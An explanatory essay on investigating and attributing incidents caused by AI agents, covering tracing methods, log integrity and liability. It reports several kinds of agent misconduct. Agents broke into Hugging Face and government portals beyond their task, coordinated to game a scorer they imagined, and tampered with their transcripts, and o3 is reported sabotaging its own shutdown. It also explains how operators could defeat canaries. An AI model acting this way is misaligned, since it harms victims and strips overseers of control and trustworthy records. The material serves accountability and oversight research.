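These counts are better than the 3,700 names on DSEWiki, because each transcript comes from a single session, whatever the agent called itself. To see how much they were missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the session that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so the researchers could see only a little over 90% of that activity.

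The agents' names still confused the researchers. Two agents had used "PHASEONE" in their names, and the first had handed its work over to the second. The word kept appearing in the messages, and the researchers took it for a stage in a joint project until their third visit. The agents also had trouble with impersonation, and eventually devised a way to sign their messages.

### What the agents wanted

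The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through one particular flaw. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer.

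An investigator with only Hugging Face's records could reasonably have inferred a different motive, that the agents were stealing the answers, because they downloaded private datasets.

TomWikiAssist's "I chose them" showed that written reasoning doesn't prove a motive. These agents' reasoning is better evidence because they wrote it while they worked, rather than in reply to an accusation, and because their behaviour fits it. For example, one leading agent appeared to lose interest in the attack after others found no link between Hugging Face's servers and the test. Agents also incriminated themselves by acknowledging that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group.

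The transcripts don't show any one agent or person deciding on the attack. OpenAI chose the test and told the agents to use only the specified flaw. One agent suggested looking for a way to reach a dataset on Hugging Face, a second found one, and a third became an important coordinator. Many of the others responded to requests from fellow agents, and one OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with one busy agent, which wasn't one of the attack's main coordinators.

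It is also unclear who or what stopped most of the agents. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, and the researchers suspect that some outside process shut them down.

### What the researchers couldn't examine or publish

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded the message boards that its agents had been using in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its own investigation.

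OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings. The report is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about the company.

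The investigation is also weaker because the researchers didn't read most of the material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the researchers had AI agents search and summarise them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but aren't confident that they would have noticed it. They spot-checked what they could, and say they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI.

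### Fifty petabytes

OpenAI's own review covered far more than one attack. Reuters reported in late September that the company was still trying to establish the full extent of its agents' activity, citing two people briefed on the matter (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). OpenAI disclosed the same day that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but it wouldn't say when the agents had posted them.

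The company said it had 50 petabytes of records to review and was working through them month by month. It estimated that one person reading plain text without a break would need 66 million years. It was using AI to help, at a cost of over $500,000 a day, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). The three outside researchers had used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, on a much smaller body of evidence.

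Few operators could pay for a search on this scale, and even an expensive search finds only cases that match its criteria. OpenAI was searching for cases where agents had accessed and changed websites, or had used passwords and other credentials. An agent that copied private data from an unprotected page, without changing anything or logging in, might not meet those criteria.

Companies also produce logs much faster than anyone can study them. *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a case study from the cloud software foundation CNCF, reports that OpenAI's internal log platform handles over nine petabytes a day. Those are general engineering logs, not agents' transcripts, but six days of them would exceed the 50 petabytes under review.

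### An email to the tip-off address

By 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The company said a notice didn't necessarily mean an agent had got into the organisation's systems or seen private information.

One recipient was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August while reviewing past agent runs. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, at least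 29 days later, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public.

Agency staff first saw the email the following afternoon, during their daily check of that inbox. They confirmed the weakness OpenAI had described on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had told the agency that it found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

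Hugging Face had seen the attack itself, whereas Services Australia learned of its break-in from OpenAI, which had found the session first. The agency therefore did not have to identify the agent, but it had to wait for OpenAI to find the incident and decide to report it.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026), it named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed. The next day, OpenAI discovered that agents had also reached a New South Wales government site in June and obtained non-public data on past bushfires. This time it told the state after a 48-hour review. Bot Mutiny counts this as the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice.

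The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then examined how the government had handled the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report such incidents by a deadline. This recommendation is more cautious than the Reuters headline *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

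### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Because there is so much to read, researchers have tried to automate part of the work. In one version of the problem, a program gets the log of a team of agents that failed at a task and has to identify which agent caused the failure and at which step.

Suppose Maria's firm uses three agents to keep the project plan up to date, and the supplier has written that the delivery will be on 10 July:

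1. The planner asks the reader for the new date.
2. The reader reports 10 June.
3. The planner asks the checker to compare this with the email.
4. The checker replies that the date is correct.
5. The planner changes the plan to 10 June.

The reader and the checker each made a mistake, and correcting either one would have saved the plan. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls the earliest such mistake the decisive error. Here it occurred at step 2, and the responsible agent is the reader.

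The Who&When benchmark contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The researchers tried three ways of using a language model to find them: reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly deciding which half contained the error. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step only 14.2%. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step.

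A later method follows the definition more closely. The model proposes a cause, works out the smallest correction and predicts whether the team would then have succeeded. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method found the right step in 47.46% of the benchmark's automatically generated cases, up from 16.67%, and in 29.31% of the harder, hand-built cases, up from 12.07%.

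Those scores come from 2025 models, and stronger ones have appeared since. But GPT-5.6 Sol made errors when it was used in METR's investigation, which is a reason to keep checking such findings by hand, even when a 2026 model produces them.

The definition also fits some incidents badly, because it assumes one shared task and a step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In the Hugging Face case, the agent that set up the main message board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. If somebody had corrected its step, the agents would probably have found one another anyway. Even in Maria's example, identifying the reader as the cause doesn't settle whether her firm should have let three agents change a delivery date without asking anyone.

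### Detecting a deleted log entry

An investigator, human or AI, also needs a log that the agents haven't altered. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, apparently to fool a scorer they imagined rather than to deceive people. Some realised they could edit files in their own workspace but correctly concluded that the real record was elsewhere.

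Although the record was kept elsewhere, about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, because agents had interfered with a part of the system that supplied the information. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. An operator therefore has to protect both the software that observes an agent's actions and the place where the results are stored.

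Chaining the entries by their hashes, as git chains commits, helps to reveal later changes. Take an invented log of an agent at work in a shop's customer database, with shortened hashes:

```
     time   action                      previous   hash
1    11:02  opens the customer list     none       4c1a
2    11:03  copies 200 addresses        4c1a       9e07
3    11:05  sends them to an outsider   9e07       b3d2
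4    11:06  reports the task finished   b3d2       61f8
```

If someone deletes entry 3, entry 4 still refers to `b3d2`, which no longer belongs to any entry. They can hide the gap by changing that reference to `9e07`. Entry 4 then has a new hash, say `e5a0`, and the chain is consistent again.

An auditor at another organisation can still detect the deletion if the shop's software sent out the latest hash at 11:07. The auditor has `61f8`, but the log now ends in `e5a0`. If the auditor's last hash is from 11:04, it is `9e07`, which still matches entry 2, and the deletion goes unnoticed. The software therefore has to send hashes often. A hash doesn't reveal the customers' addresses, but it can't restore the missing entry, which requires a full copy.

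The outside copy matters even if no agent can touch the log, because the company that keeps the log may have its own reasons to change it. METR's researchers saw no sign that OpenAI had cut anything from the transcripts, but they had to rely partly on the company's word. If OpenAI had regularly sent hashes of the transcripts to another party, the researchers could have checked whether the transcripts had changed since they were hashed. The hashes wouldn't have exposed the false entries that agents had already put into the transcripts.

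Finally, someone has to keep the log. OpenAI stopped one problem on 6 July by switching to a fresh copy of its internal system, but the switch erased the messages that earlier agents had left for one another there, which were evidence of how the problem had developed. Victims also need their own logs to check what a provider tells them. OpenAI informed New South Wales about the bushfire data at least three months after the access in June, so a retention period like Wikipedia's would have been too short.

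## Tracing an agent to the account behind it, 2026

OpenAI found by searching its own logs that agents had taken New South Wales's bushfire data, which is how the state learned of it. A victim who discovers the harm first has to trace the agent back to an account. Suppose an agent keeps booking lorries with a haulier and cancelling them an hour before collection. The haulier has the messages, their times and the email address they came from, but these don't show which company runs the model or which of its customers is using it.

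The provider knows which customer's account made each call to the model. But it can't see what the agent does with the model's answers, and it may be handling a huge number of other sessions, so a complaint about cancelled lorries gives it little to search for.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can often connect an agent to the account behind it with platform records, payment trails and court orders. They worry that each case takes a separate investigation, and that agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. They propose a shortcut that, unlike the agent IDs of 2024, doesn't require the agent to identify itself.

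### Planting a canary

A *canary* is a recognisable signal that somebody places where an agent will read it, so that the provider can later find it in its logs. In the haulier's case, the method would work like this:

1. **Plant.** The haulier reports the problem to an authorised investigator, such as the police or the email company's abuse team. The investigator adds an invented booking reference, HB-7Q4K92, to the haulier's next reply.
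2. **Note the time.** The agent reads the reply at 10:15, and its software passes the text to the model.
3. **Ask.** The investigator sends the reference to each provider that might be running the model and asks it to search from 10:10 to 10:20. The extra minutes allow for delays and inaccurate clocks.
4. **Search.** Each provider checks what its customers' sessions sent to the model in that period.

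One provider's log might contain these entries:

```
time    session   account   text sent to the model
10:14   c310      88102     "Summarise this lease ..."
10:15   8f21      40377     "... your reference is HB-7Q4K92 ..."
10:16   d97a      51660     "Write a poem for my aunt ..."
```

The provider now knows that account 40377 is involved. It can warn the customer, suspend the account or pass the result to the investigator, who never sees the lease or the poem.

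This case is easy because the agent reads the haulier's replies. Nobody can write to an agent that only visits websites, so the investigator has to guess where it will go next, plant canaries there and set up an alert for when something reads them. If the agent goes elsewhere, the search fails.

The method is also harder to use once the agent has stopped. But Chocron and colleagues point out that any long passage the agent read can serve as a canary if no other session in the period contains it. The haulier's ordinary replies might therefore be enough to trace the account, as long as the provider still has its logs.

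### Exact strings and signals carried by meaning

When the operator wasn't trying to hide, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had put into a conversation. They also recovered every random identifier they had planted in web servers a hacking agent was attacking. A long random string almost never turns up by chance, so false matches are rare.

However, the string has to reach the model unchanged. A phone agent's speech recognition may mishear a reference, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before the main model reads it. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also use software to reword everything the agent receives.

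Chocron and colleagues therefore designed a second kind of canary, based on a text's meaning or style. In a conversation, the investigator might write as an impatient person who keeps mentioning the weather and answers questions with questions. These traits can survive rewording, and the provider uses a trained classifier to look for them.

Many innocent customers are impatient too, so that trait alone can't identify an account. The investigator therefore plants *k* signals, drawn at random from a long list and kept secret from the operator. The provider must find at least *m* of them in a session to report a match. For conversations, the list had 30 traits, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five.

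Suppose each trait appears in one ordinary conversation in ten, independently of the others. An innocent conversation then has about a 0.9% chance of showing at least three of the five secret traits. Requiring all five would reduce this to 0.001%, but the provider would miss the right session if even one trait went undetected. Real traits aren't independent, since impatient people may also ask more questions, so the researchers had to measure the error rates.

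### Results in three settings

They tested the method on web pages, conversations and hacking exercises. For the web test, they added signals to pages from a sample of 10,000 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The conversations were synthetic: a language model wrote 200,000 of them, each with twelve messages. In the third test, an agent tried to solve 15 practice hacking challenges. With five signals planted, Chocron and colleagues report these results:

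| Setting | Signals required | Marked sessions found | Innocent sessions wrongly matched | Innocent sessions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | about 200,000 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The recovery rates are similar, but the false-positive rates differ widely. Requiring all five signals on web pages cuts the false-positive rate from 10.6% to 2.0%, but also lowers recovery to 86.3%.

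The hacking figures are the least certain because they come from only 28 marked sessions, of which the method found 27. The researchers also chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how different settings did on the same 150 innocent sessions, which probably makes the result look a little better than it would on new ones. In both the web and hacking tests, the marked texts were longer than the innocent ones. A longer text gives the classifier more chances to find a trait, so some of the recovery may be due to length.

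The researchers then had software rewrite what the agent read. General rewording barely affected the web result and lowered recovery to 92.9% in the hacking exercises and 83.1% in conversations. Rewriting by an opponent who knew the full list of possible signals, but not which five were in use, lowered recovery further, to 71.4% in the hacking exercises and 19.2% in conversations. Recovery was still 93.9% on web pages, where a signal tends to appear in many places.

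Rewriting also made the agents less effective, because the signals are part of the information they need. In runs with six or seven signals, the informed rewriting more than halved the share of challenges the hacking agent solved. In conversations with nine signals, it removed over a quarter of the names and numbers and doubled the length of the messages. These runs used different settings from those behind the recovery figures, so they don't show what an operator would have to give up to reach 19.2%.

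An operator could also discard every message that might contain a canary. Under a stricter version of the test, this meant discarding 84% of innocent conversations. A scammer who depends on replies could hardly accept that loss. But five signals in a conversation are weak protection against an operator who knows the list and can tolerate some garbled messages.

### One right match among 150 wrong ones

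Even a false-positive rate of 1.5% produces many false matches, because the provider has to search many unrelated sessions to find the right one. If 10,000 unrelated sessions were active during the haulier's ten minutes, about 150 would match by chance, alongside the one the investigator wants. An account picked at random from those matches would have less than a 1% chance of being the right one.

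This is a *base-rate* problem. When a test looks for something very rare, most of its positive results can be wrong even if the test is usually right. The 1.5% is the share of innocent sessions that match. The investigator needs the share of matches that are innocent, which here is over 99%.

Planting nine signals and requiring six reduces the false-positive rate in conversations to 0.2%. That still gives about 20 false matches among 10,000 sessions, and the test finds only 79.0% of marked sessions. About one time in five, the list would contain only false matches. A large provider could have far more than 10,000 sessions active at once, and a million would produce 2,000 false matches.

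If none of the providers the investigator asks runs the agent's model, every match is false. Each provider may still return a list of plausible accounts, and the investigator could not tell from the lists that the right one is missing.

The investigator could reduce the number of false matches by repeating the exercise with new signals. If false matches were due only to chance, only two or three of the 150 sessions would match again. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since long sessions that cover many subjects would be likely to match both times.

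Comparing the matched sessions with the messages the haulier received would help more. The provider's staff could read 151 sessions, and the one about cancelled lorries should stand out. Chocron and colleagues expect providers to use the method in roughly this way, to turn an impossible search into a list that people can review.

A match on meaning is therefore a reason to examine a session, but it is far too weak by itself to justify suspending an account or naming its owner. A match on a random string is much stronger evidence, but it shows only that the session contained the string. If the haulier pasted the exchange into a chatbot to ask whether it was a scam, the haulier's own account would match.

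### Who has to cooperate

The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers, because no provider has a log of the agent's activity. Chocron and colleagues argue that even criminals often use hosted models, which are convenient and more capable. An operator who fears being traced could still choose to run a weaker model themselves.

The provider also has to search honestly and keep the request secret from the operator. Secrecy would have been impossible in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was both provider and operator.

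Even an honest provider may trace an agent only to an intermediary. If a company sells a booking assistant built on the provider's model, account 40377 could belong to that company and serve thousands of its customers. The company would then have to search its own records to identify the customer.

No provider has reported trying the method on its live logs. The researchers timed searches for exact strings in collections of up to 13,000 web pages and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of pages. This is encouraging, but the tests didn't measure how much computing it would take to run classifiers over a large provider's traffic. They also don't show whether a court would order such a search or accept a match as evidence.

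The method could also help someone trace people who have done nothing wrong. A government could plant a string on a page that dissidents read, then ask providers to identify the accounts whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and keep records for audit. These rules would protect dissidents only if the provider could refuse a government that called its own request legitimate.

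### Watermarks in text and actions

Other methods start from what an agent writes or does and look for signs of where it came from. They answer different questions:

| Method | What it can help to establish | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | Which session and account read a planted signal | The provider's |
| Ordinary text watermark | Whether a particular company's model helped to write a text | The provider's |
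| Watermark with a customer number | Which customer requested a text | The provider's |
| Model fingerprint | Which model is behind an agent | Nobody's, if the agent interacts with the investigator's site |
| Style analysis | Whether an agent probably made a change, and which product | Nobody's |

A language model writes one token at a time. In the best-known kind of text watermark, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two groups at each step, and the software slightly favours one group. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If the groups are equal in size, an unmarked text of 300 tokens should contain about 150 from the favoured group. A count of 190 or more would occur by chance a few times in a million.

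Short texts don't provide enough evidence. If 13 of a text's 20 tokens are favoured, the proportion is similar, but this happens by chance about 13% of the time. The EU's code of practice calls for watermarks only in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, according to PPC Land. Many of an agent's actions, including the change to Maria's delivery date, involve much less text.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermarking works* states that its watermark contains no identifying information and can't lead to a person, organisation or chat. It indicates only how likely it is that Claude was involved. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) explains that the watermark may appear even when somebody used Claude just to proofread their own writing.

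Chocron and colleagues say that watermarks can at best identify the model, not the account. That is true of Anthropic's, but researchers are working on watermarks that carry more information. *PURA* (2026) discusses including the user who requested the text, the time and the model version. *HiMark* (2026) fits 32 bits into 300 tokens, enough for over four billion customer numbers, and reports an extraction accuracy of 90.01% after paraphrasing. If that means 90% of individual bits are recovered correctly, about three of the 32 would be wrong, and without error correction the number could belong to another customer.

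Forgery would then become a more serious problem. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) finds that watermarks that survive heavy editing are open to misuse, because someone can change a harmless text into a malicious one and leave the watermark in place. Marks that nobody can forge, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. A forger can use an ordinary watermark to make a company's model look responsible, but could use one containing a customer number to incriminate a person. Every customer's ordinary writing would also carry a number that the provider could trace.

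Many agents leave little text to examine. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the evidence is often a series of actions. Some researchers therefore put the watermark in the agent's choices. If Maria's agent could equally well open the plan or the supplier's email first, a secret key could decide the order. A long series of such choices could encode an identifier for the agent's owner.

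These watermarks can also be fragile. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) reports that paraphrasing what the agent read reduced recovery of the hidden bits to 16.8% in a test of one earlier scheme. Nobody had tested whether an attacker could forge another owner's mark in the earlier schemes. The paper proposes a sturdier design that carries about half as much information per step. But someone still has to build the mark into the agent, and an operator who planned to harass the haulier would have no reason to.

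### Recognising the model

A website can sometimes identify the model behind an agent from how the agent behaves there. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) distinguished among 25 models with a mean accuracy of 99.0%. In simulated attacks, *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) picked the right model from 15 about 90% of the time. It also identified the program running the model, out of four candidates, in 92% of cases. Agents told to conceal their identity still left useful evidence.

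These results depend on the researchers having already studied the model. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identified browsing agents' models from their clicks and timing. The model that was easiest to identify when the classifier had trained on it was one of the hardest to recognise as unfamiliar when it hadn't, and in three of four tests the classifier did worse than chance. A website using such a classifier may therefore confidently mistake a newly released model for another one.

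A correct result still applies to everyone who uses the model. If someone had run such a test on the agents at DSEWiki, investigators might have learned which provider to ask, but not who the operator was. In the haulier's case, an investigator could use a fingerprint to choose the provider and then a canary to find the session. An open model would make this harder, because many companies may host it.

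### Recognising a coding agent's style

Style analysis can be used on work that an agent has already finished. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, studied 33,580 pull requests from five known coding agents. His classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. (F1 combines two measures: how many of the right cases a test finds, and how many of its answers are right.)

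A later study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed the agents' names and labels before trying to identify them. The overall score was still about 0.95, with most of the evidence coming from the descriptions of the changes and very little from the code itself. For example, OpenAI's Codex wrote unusually short descriptions, and 97% of Copilot's pull requests began with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code was much harder to recognise without its label, with a score of 0.45.

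Ghaleb also distinguished agents' pull requests from people's, with a score of 0.89. The test used equal numbers of each, which makes the task look easier than it is in a project where agents make few of the changes.

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors under more realistic conditions. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and removed the agents' labels. Of the recent commits they used for testing, 5.9% came from labelled agents. The detector with the highest precision found about half of these, but only 33.2% of the commits it flagged were from agents.

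In a project with 1,000 commits, 59 would come from agents. The detector would flag about 88 commits, 29 from agents and 59 from people, and miss the other 30 from agents. Some of the flagged commits counted as human may have come from agents, because the researchers had to count unlabelled commits as human. But a maintainer who rejected every flagged commit would probably turn away a lot of human work.

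The detectors relied heavily on length. In a typical repository, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, one detector ranked a Claude Code commit above a human one only 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The detectors could therefore mistake a programmer who writes long messages for an agent, or miss an agent instructed to be brief.

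Horikawa and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which commits to review first. They want the makers of coding agents to record attribution when the commit is made, since a detector can't restore a label that somebody has removed.

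## Who answers for an identified agent, 2024 to 2026

Even if every method described so far had worked in Maria's case, the haulier might know which session moved the delivery date to 10 June, which model it used and whose account paid for it, and still not know who owes money for the lorries. Maria's firm and the provider could each have a valid argument, the firm that the model misread a clear email, and the provider that the firm shouldn't have let an agent change dates unsupervised.

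Tang and Saadé (2026) treat deciding who answers for an agent's act as a separate problem from finding the act's source. Their report, *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, which the Institute for Security and Technology published with funding from Microsoft, points out that if the agent stayed within its authority, tracing the act to it doesn't settle whether its safeguards were inadequate, whether somebody had tampered with it, or which company should have prevented the harm.

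They want records of who authorised an agent, how its settings changed and which rules governed it, similar to the lists of components that some software makers supply with their programs. Such records would answer many of the haulier's questions. But one agent may work for several people at once, and its actions may result from a combination of an ambiguous instruction, the model's reasoning and something it read while working. A complete record would then show several causes without settling how to divide the bill.

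### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity the law might need. *Thin identity* connects an AI's act to the person or company it acted for. It resembles the checks banks make on their customers, and prevents the law from blaming one person for another's agent. Delegation tokens and China's split-knowledge scheme are both meant to establish thin identity. *Thick identity* concerns the AI itself, and establishes which models, sessions and sub-agents belong together as one lasting agent with a consistent set of goals.

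The paper argues that thin identity isn't enough, because people use agents to avoid making or checking every decision. Some harms will therefore come from choices that no human could reasonably have foreseen, and holding a human liable for those harms won't prevent them. When a shop worker commits a murder, the law punishes the worker and doesn't rely on suing the shop. The paper proposes that the law similarly be able to sanction an AI agent directly, for example by taking money it needs for its task. This assumes only that AIs change their behaviour when an action carries a penalty, not that they are conscious.

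A sanction has to affect whatever made the decision. The paper illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are so hard to tell apart that Anna is blamed for everything. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins are equally happy when either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and the law has to treat them as one.

It isn't clear which twins AI agents resemble. The paper cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that this was their only copy. The paper takes this as a sign that some models extend their concern to copies of themselves. That is possible, but a change of wording can affect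 a model's behaviour for many other reasons.

It is also unclear what to count as one agent. Two copies may share a model but have different memories, and a long-running agent may receive updates until little of the original is left. About 700 sessions joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some took over work that others had begun. They could be counted as separate agents or, because they shared a purpose, perhaps as a single one.

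### A company run by AIs

The paper's proposed remedy, which avoids counting, is a new kind of company called an *A-corp*, run by AIs and owned by people. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and its owners' names would be on record.

The owner gives a secret key to the AI that manages the A-corp. That AI can issue limited tokens to other AIs, much like the delegation token for Maria's agent, and a bank or shop checks the token before acting on a request. An act that carries a valid token counts as the A-corp's own, even if a sub-agent exceeded its instructions. This provides thin identity, because the token can be traced to the A-corp and the A-corp to its owner.

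Thick identity is supposed to develop over time. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold both. The AIs in charge would therefore have a reason to share keys only with others that have the same goals. An A-corp that trusted the wrong ones would lose its resources and fail, so those that survived would behave like a single agent, however many models and sessions they contained. This is a prediction about competition between thousands of A-corps that don't exist yet. It is less convincing for an A-corp that someone sets up for one short job, because the A-corp may have little to lose once the job is done.

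An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had put in. Courts could hold an owner liable for more if the owner had given the A-corp too little money, used it for fraud or ordered the harmful act. The paper argues that extra liability wouldn't deter harm the owner couldn't practicably have prevented. That may be true, but if an A-corp with £500 causes £40,000 of damage, it still can't cover the other £39,500 of the victim's loss.

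### One slow home network

The paper's story set in 2030 is a good test of attribution. A resident lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection, and Claude launches 17 copies of itself. Some copies consult a service built on GPT-7, while small open-source Qwen agents examine nearby equipment. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them, and the Qwens also consult MeshBoost, a network-mapping service with its own AIs. The connection improves. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home has been using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. The Qwens no longer exist. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routes, and nobody admits to running it.

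Now suppose the resident and MeshBoost had each used an A-corp. The resident's A-corp gave the Qwens a token that let them only look at nearby routers and take notes. It gave the GPT-7 service permission to read the settings but not change them.

If MeshBoost's AI had wrongly told the others that the contractor's network was open to the public, that message would carry the signature of MeshBoost's A-corp. If one of the 17 copies had approved the route, its token would lead to the resident's A-corp. The unexplained build number would matter much less, because the resident's equipment could reject any approval without a valid token. The A-corps would therefore resolve much of the confusion between the firms.

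The A-corps' records would help the defence contractor less. Its router didn't require a token, so its log might show only a device and a time. Investigators would have to trace the connection to the home by other means before they could use any of the records. A bank can refuse to deal with an agent that has no token, but an agent that enters a network without permission doesn't need the network owner to accept one.

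The proposal's rule makes this worse, because an act without a certificate doesn't legally count as the A-corp's. The contractor might have to show that the resident or one of the companies had been careless, the kind of case A-corps were meant to simplify. The paper suggests that governments may eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for capable agents. This would bring in careless operators, but not those who run agents in secret.

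### User, operator, provider and platform

A-corps are only a proposal, so responsibility currently has to fall on people and existing organisations. In Maria's case, suppose that her firm set up the agent for its staff. The firm is then the operator, and Maria, who gives the agent tasks, is its user. Each party controls something different and holds different evidence:

| Party | What it controls | What it can usually prove |
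|---|---|---|
| User (Maria) | The request, and whether to check the result | What she asked for, if the conversation survives |
| Operator (her firm) | The agent's permissions, standing instructions and approval rules | How it set up the agent, and what its own systems recorded |
| Provider | The model's training and built-in safeguards | Which account called the model, and the text that went in and came out |
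| Platform (the host of the shared page) | Who may edit, and what the history shows | Which account made the change, and when |

**User.** Maria started the task and could have checked the date. The US appeals court that ruled on Perplexity's shopping agent also treated the user as the one who accesses Amazon's computers. But Maria didn't choose the model or its permissions, and an agent is of little use to her if she has to repeat all its work. Tang and Saadé add that people who supervise a reliable agent gradually lose the habit of questioning it and may be poorly prepared to take over when it fails.

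The firm operating the agent benefits from it, could have limited it to suggesting changes, and already deals with the haulier. Tang and Saadé cite the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid as a sign that large companies can't escape responsibility by blaming a supplier's technology. But the firm can't inspect or repair the model, and if the same fault changes dates for a thousand of the supplier's other customers, the firm looks more like another victim.

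**Provider.** Only the provider can correct the model for everyone, and its logs may be the only evidence of how the mistake happened. Some of the experts Tang and Saadé consulted compared providers to manufacturers, who often have to pay for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't careless. But the provider may not know that its customer connected the model to a delivery schedule. If it had to pay for every customer's mistakes, it would have a strong reason to monitor all its customers closely.

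**Platform.** The page's host could keep better records and require agents to use separate accounts. But it only carried out a change that an authorised account requested. If platforms bear the responsibility, Tang and Saadé expect them to restrict agents severely, which would also affect operators who had done nothing wrong.

Existing law offers several comparisons for an AI agent, and the choice between them can decide who pays. If the agent is like an employee, the firm answers for what it does within its job. If it is like a product, the manufacturer answers for defects. If it is like a tool, responsibility may fall on whoever was using it. Tang and Saadé find that none of these fits well. Liability usually depends on whether someone could foresee the harm, authorised the act and had control, and all three are harder to establish with an agent. An agent has no intent that a court would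 recognise, and its "job" can change with its instructions, tools and memory.

They suggest, as a starting point for discussion, that the parties use contracts, technical limits and insurance to decide in advance who will answer for what. This would let companies price the risk. But a contract between Maria's firm and the provider normally wouldn't bind the haulier, and a large provider could use its terms to push the risk onto small customers. In a case like Maria's, it seems fairest to let the haulier claim from the firm, and leave the firm to recover the money from the provider if the model was at fault. The haulier then has to pursue only one company, and the firm and the provider, which have the logs, can settle any dispute about them.

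### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

That argument requires logs to exist. The EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to record events automatically. The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it, which here would be the operator, will each have to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

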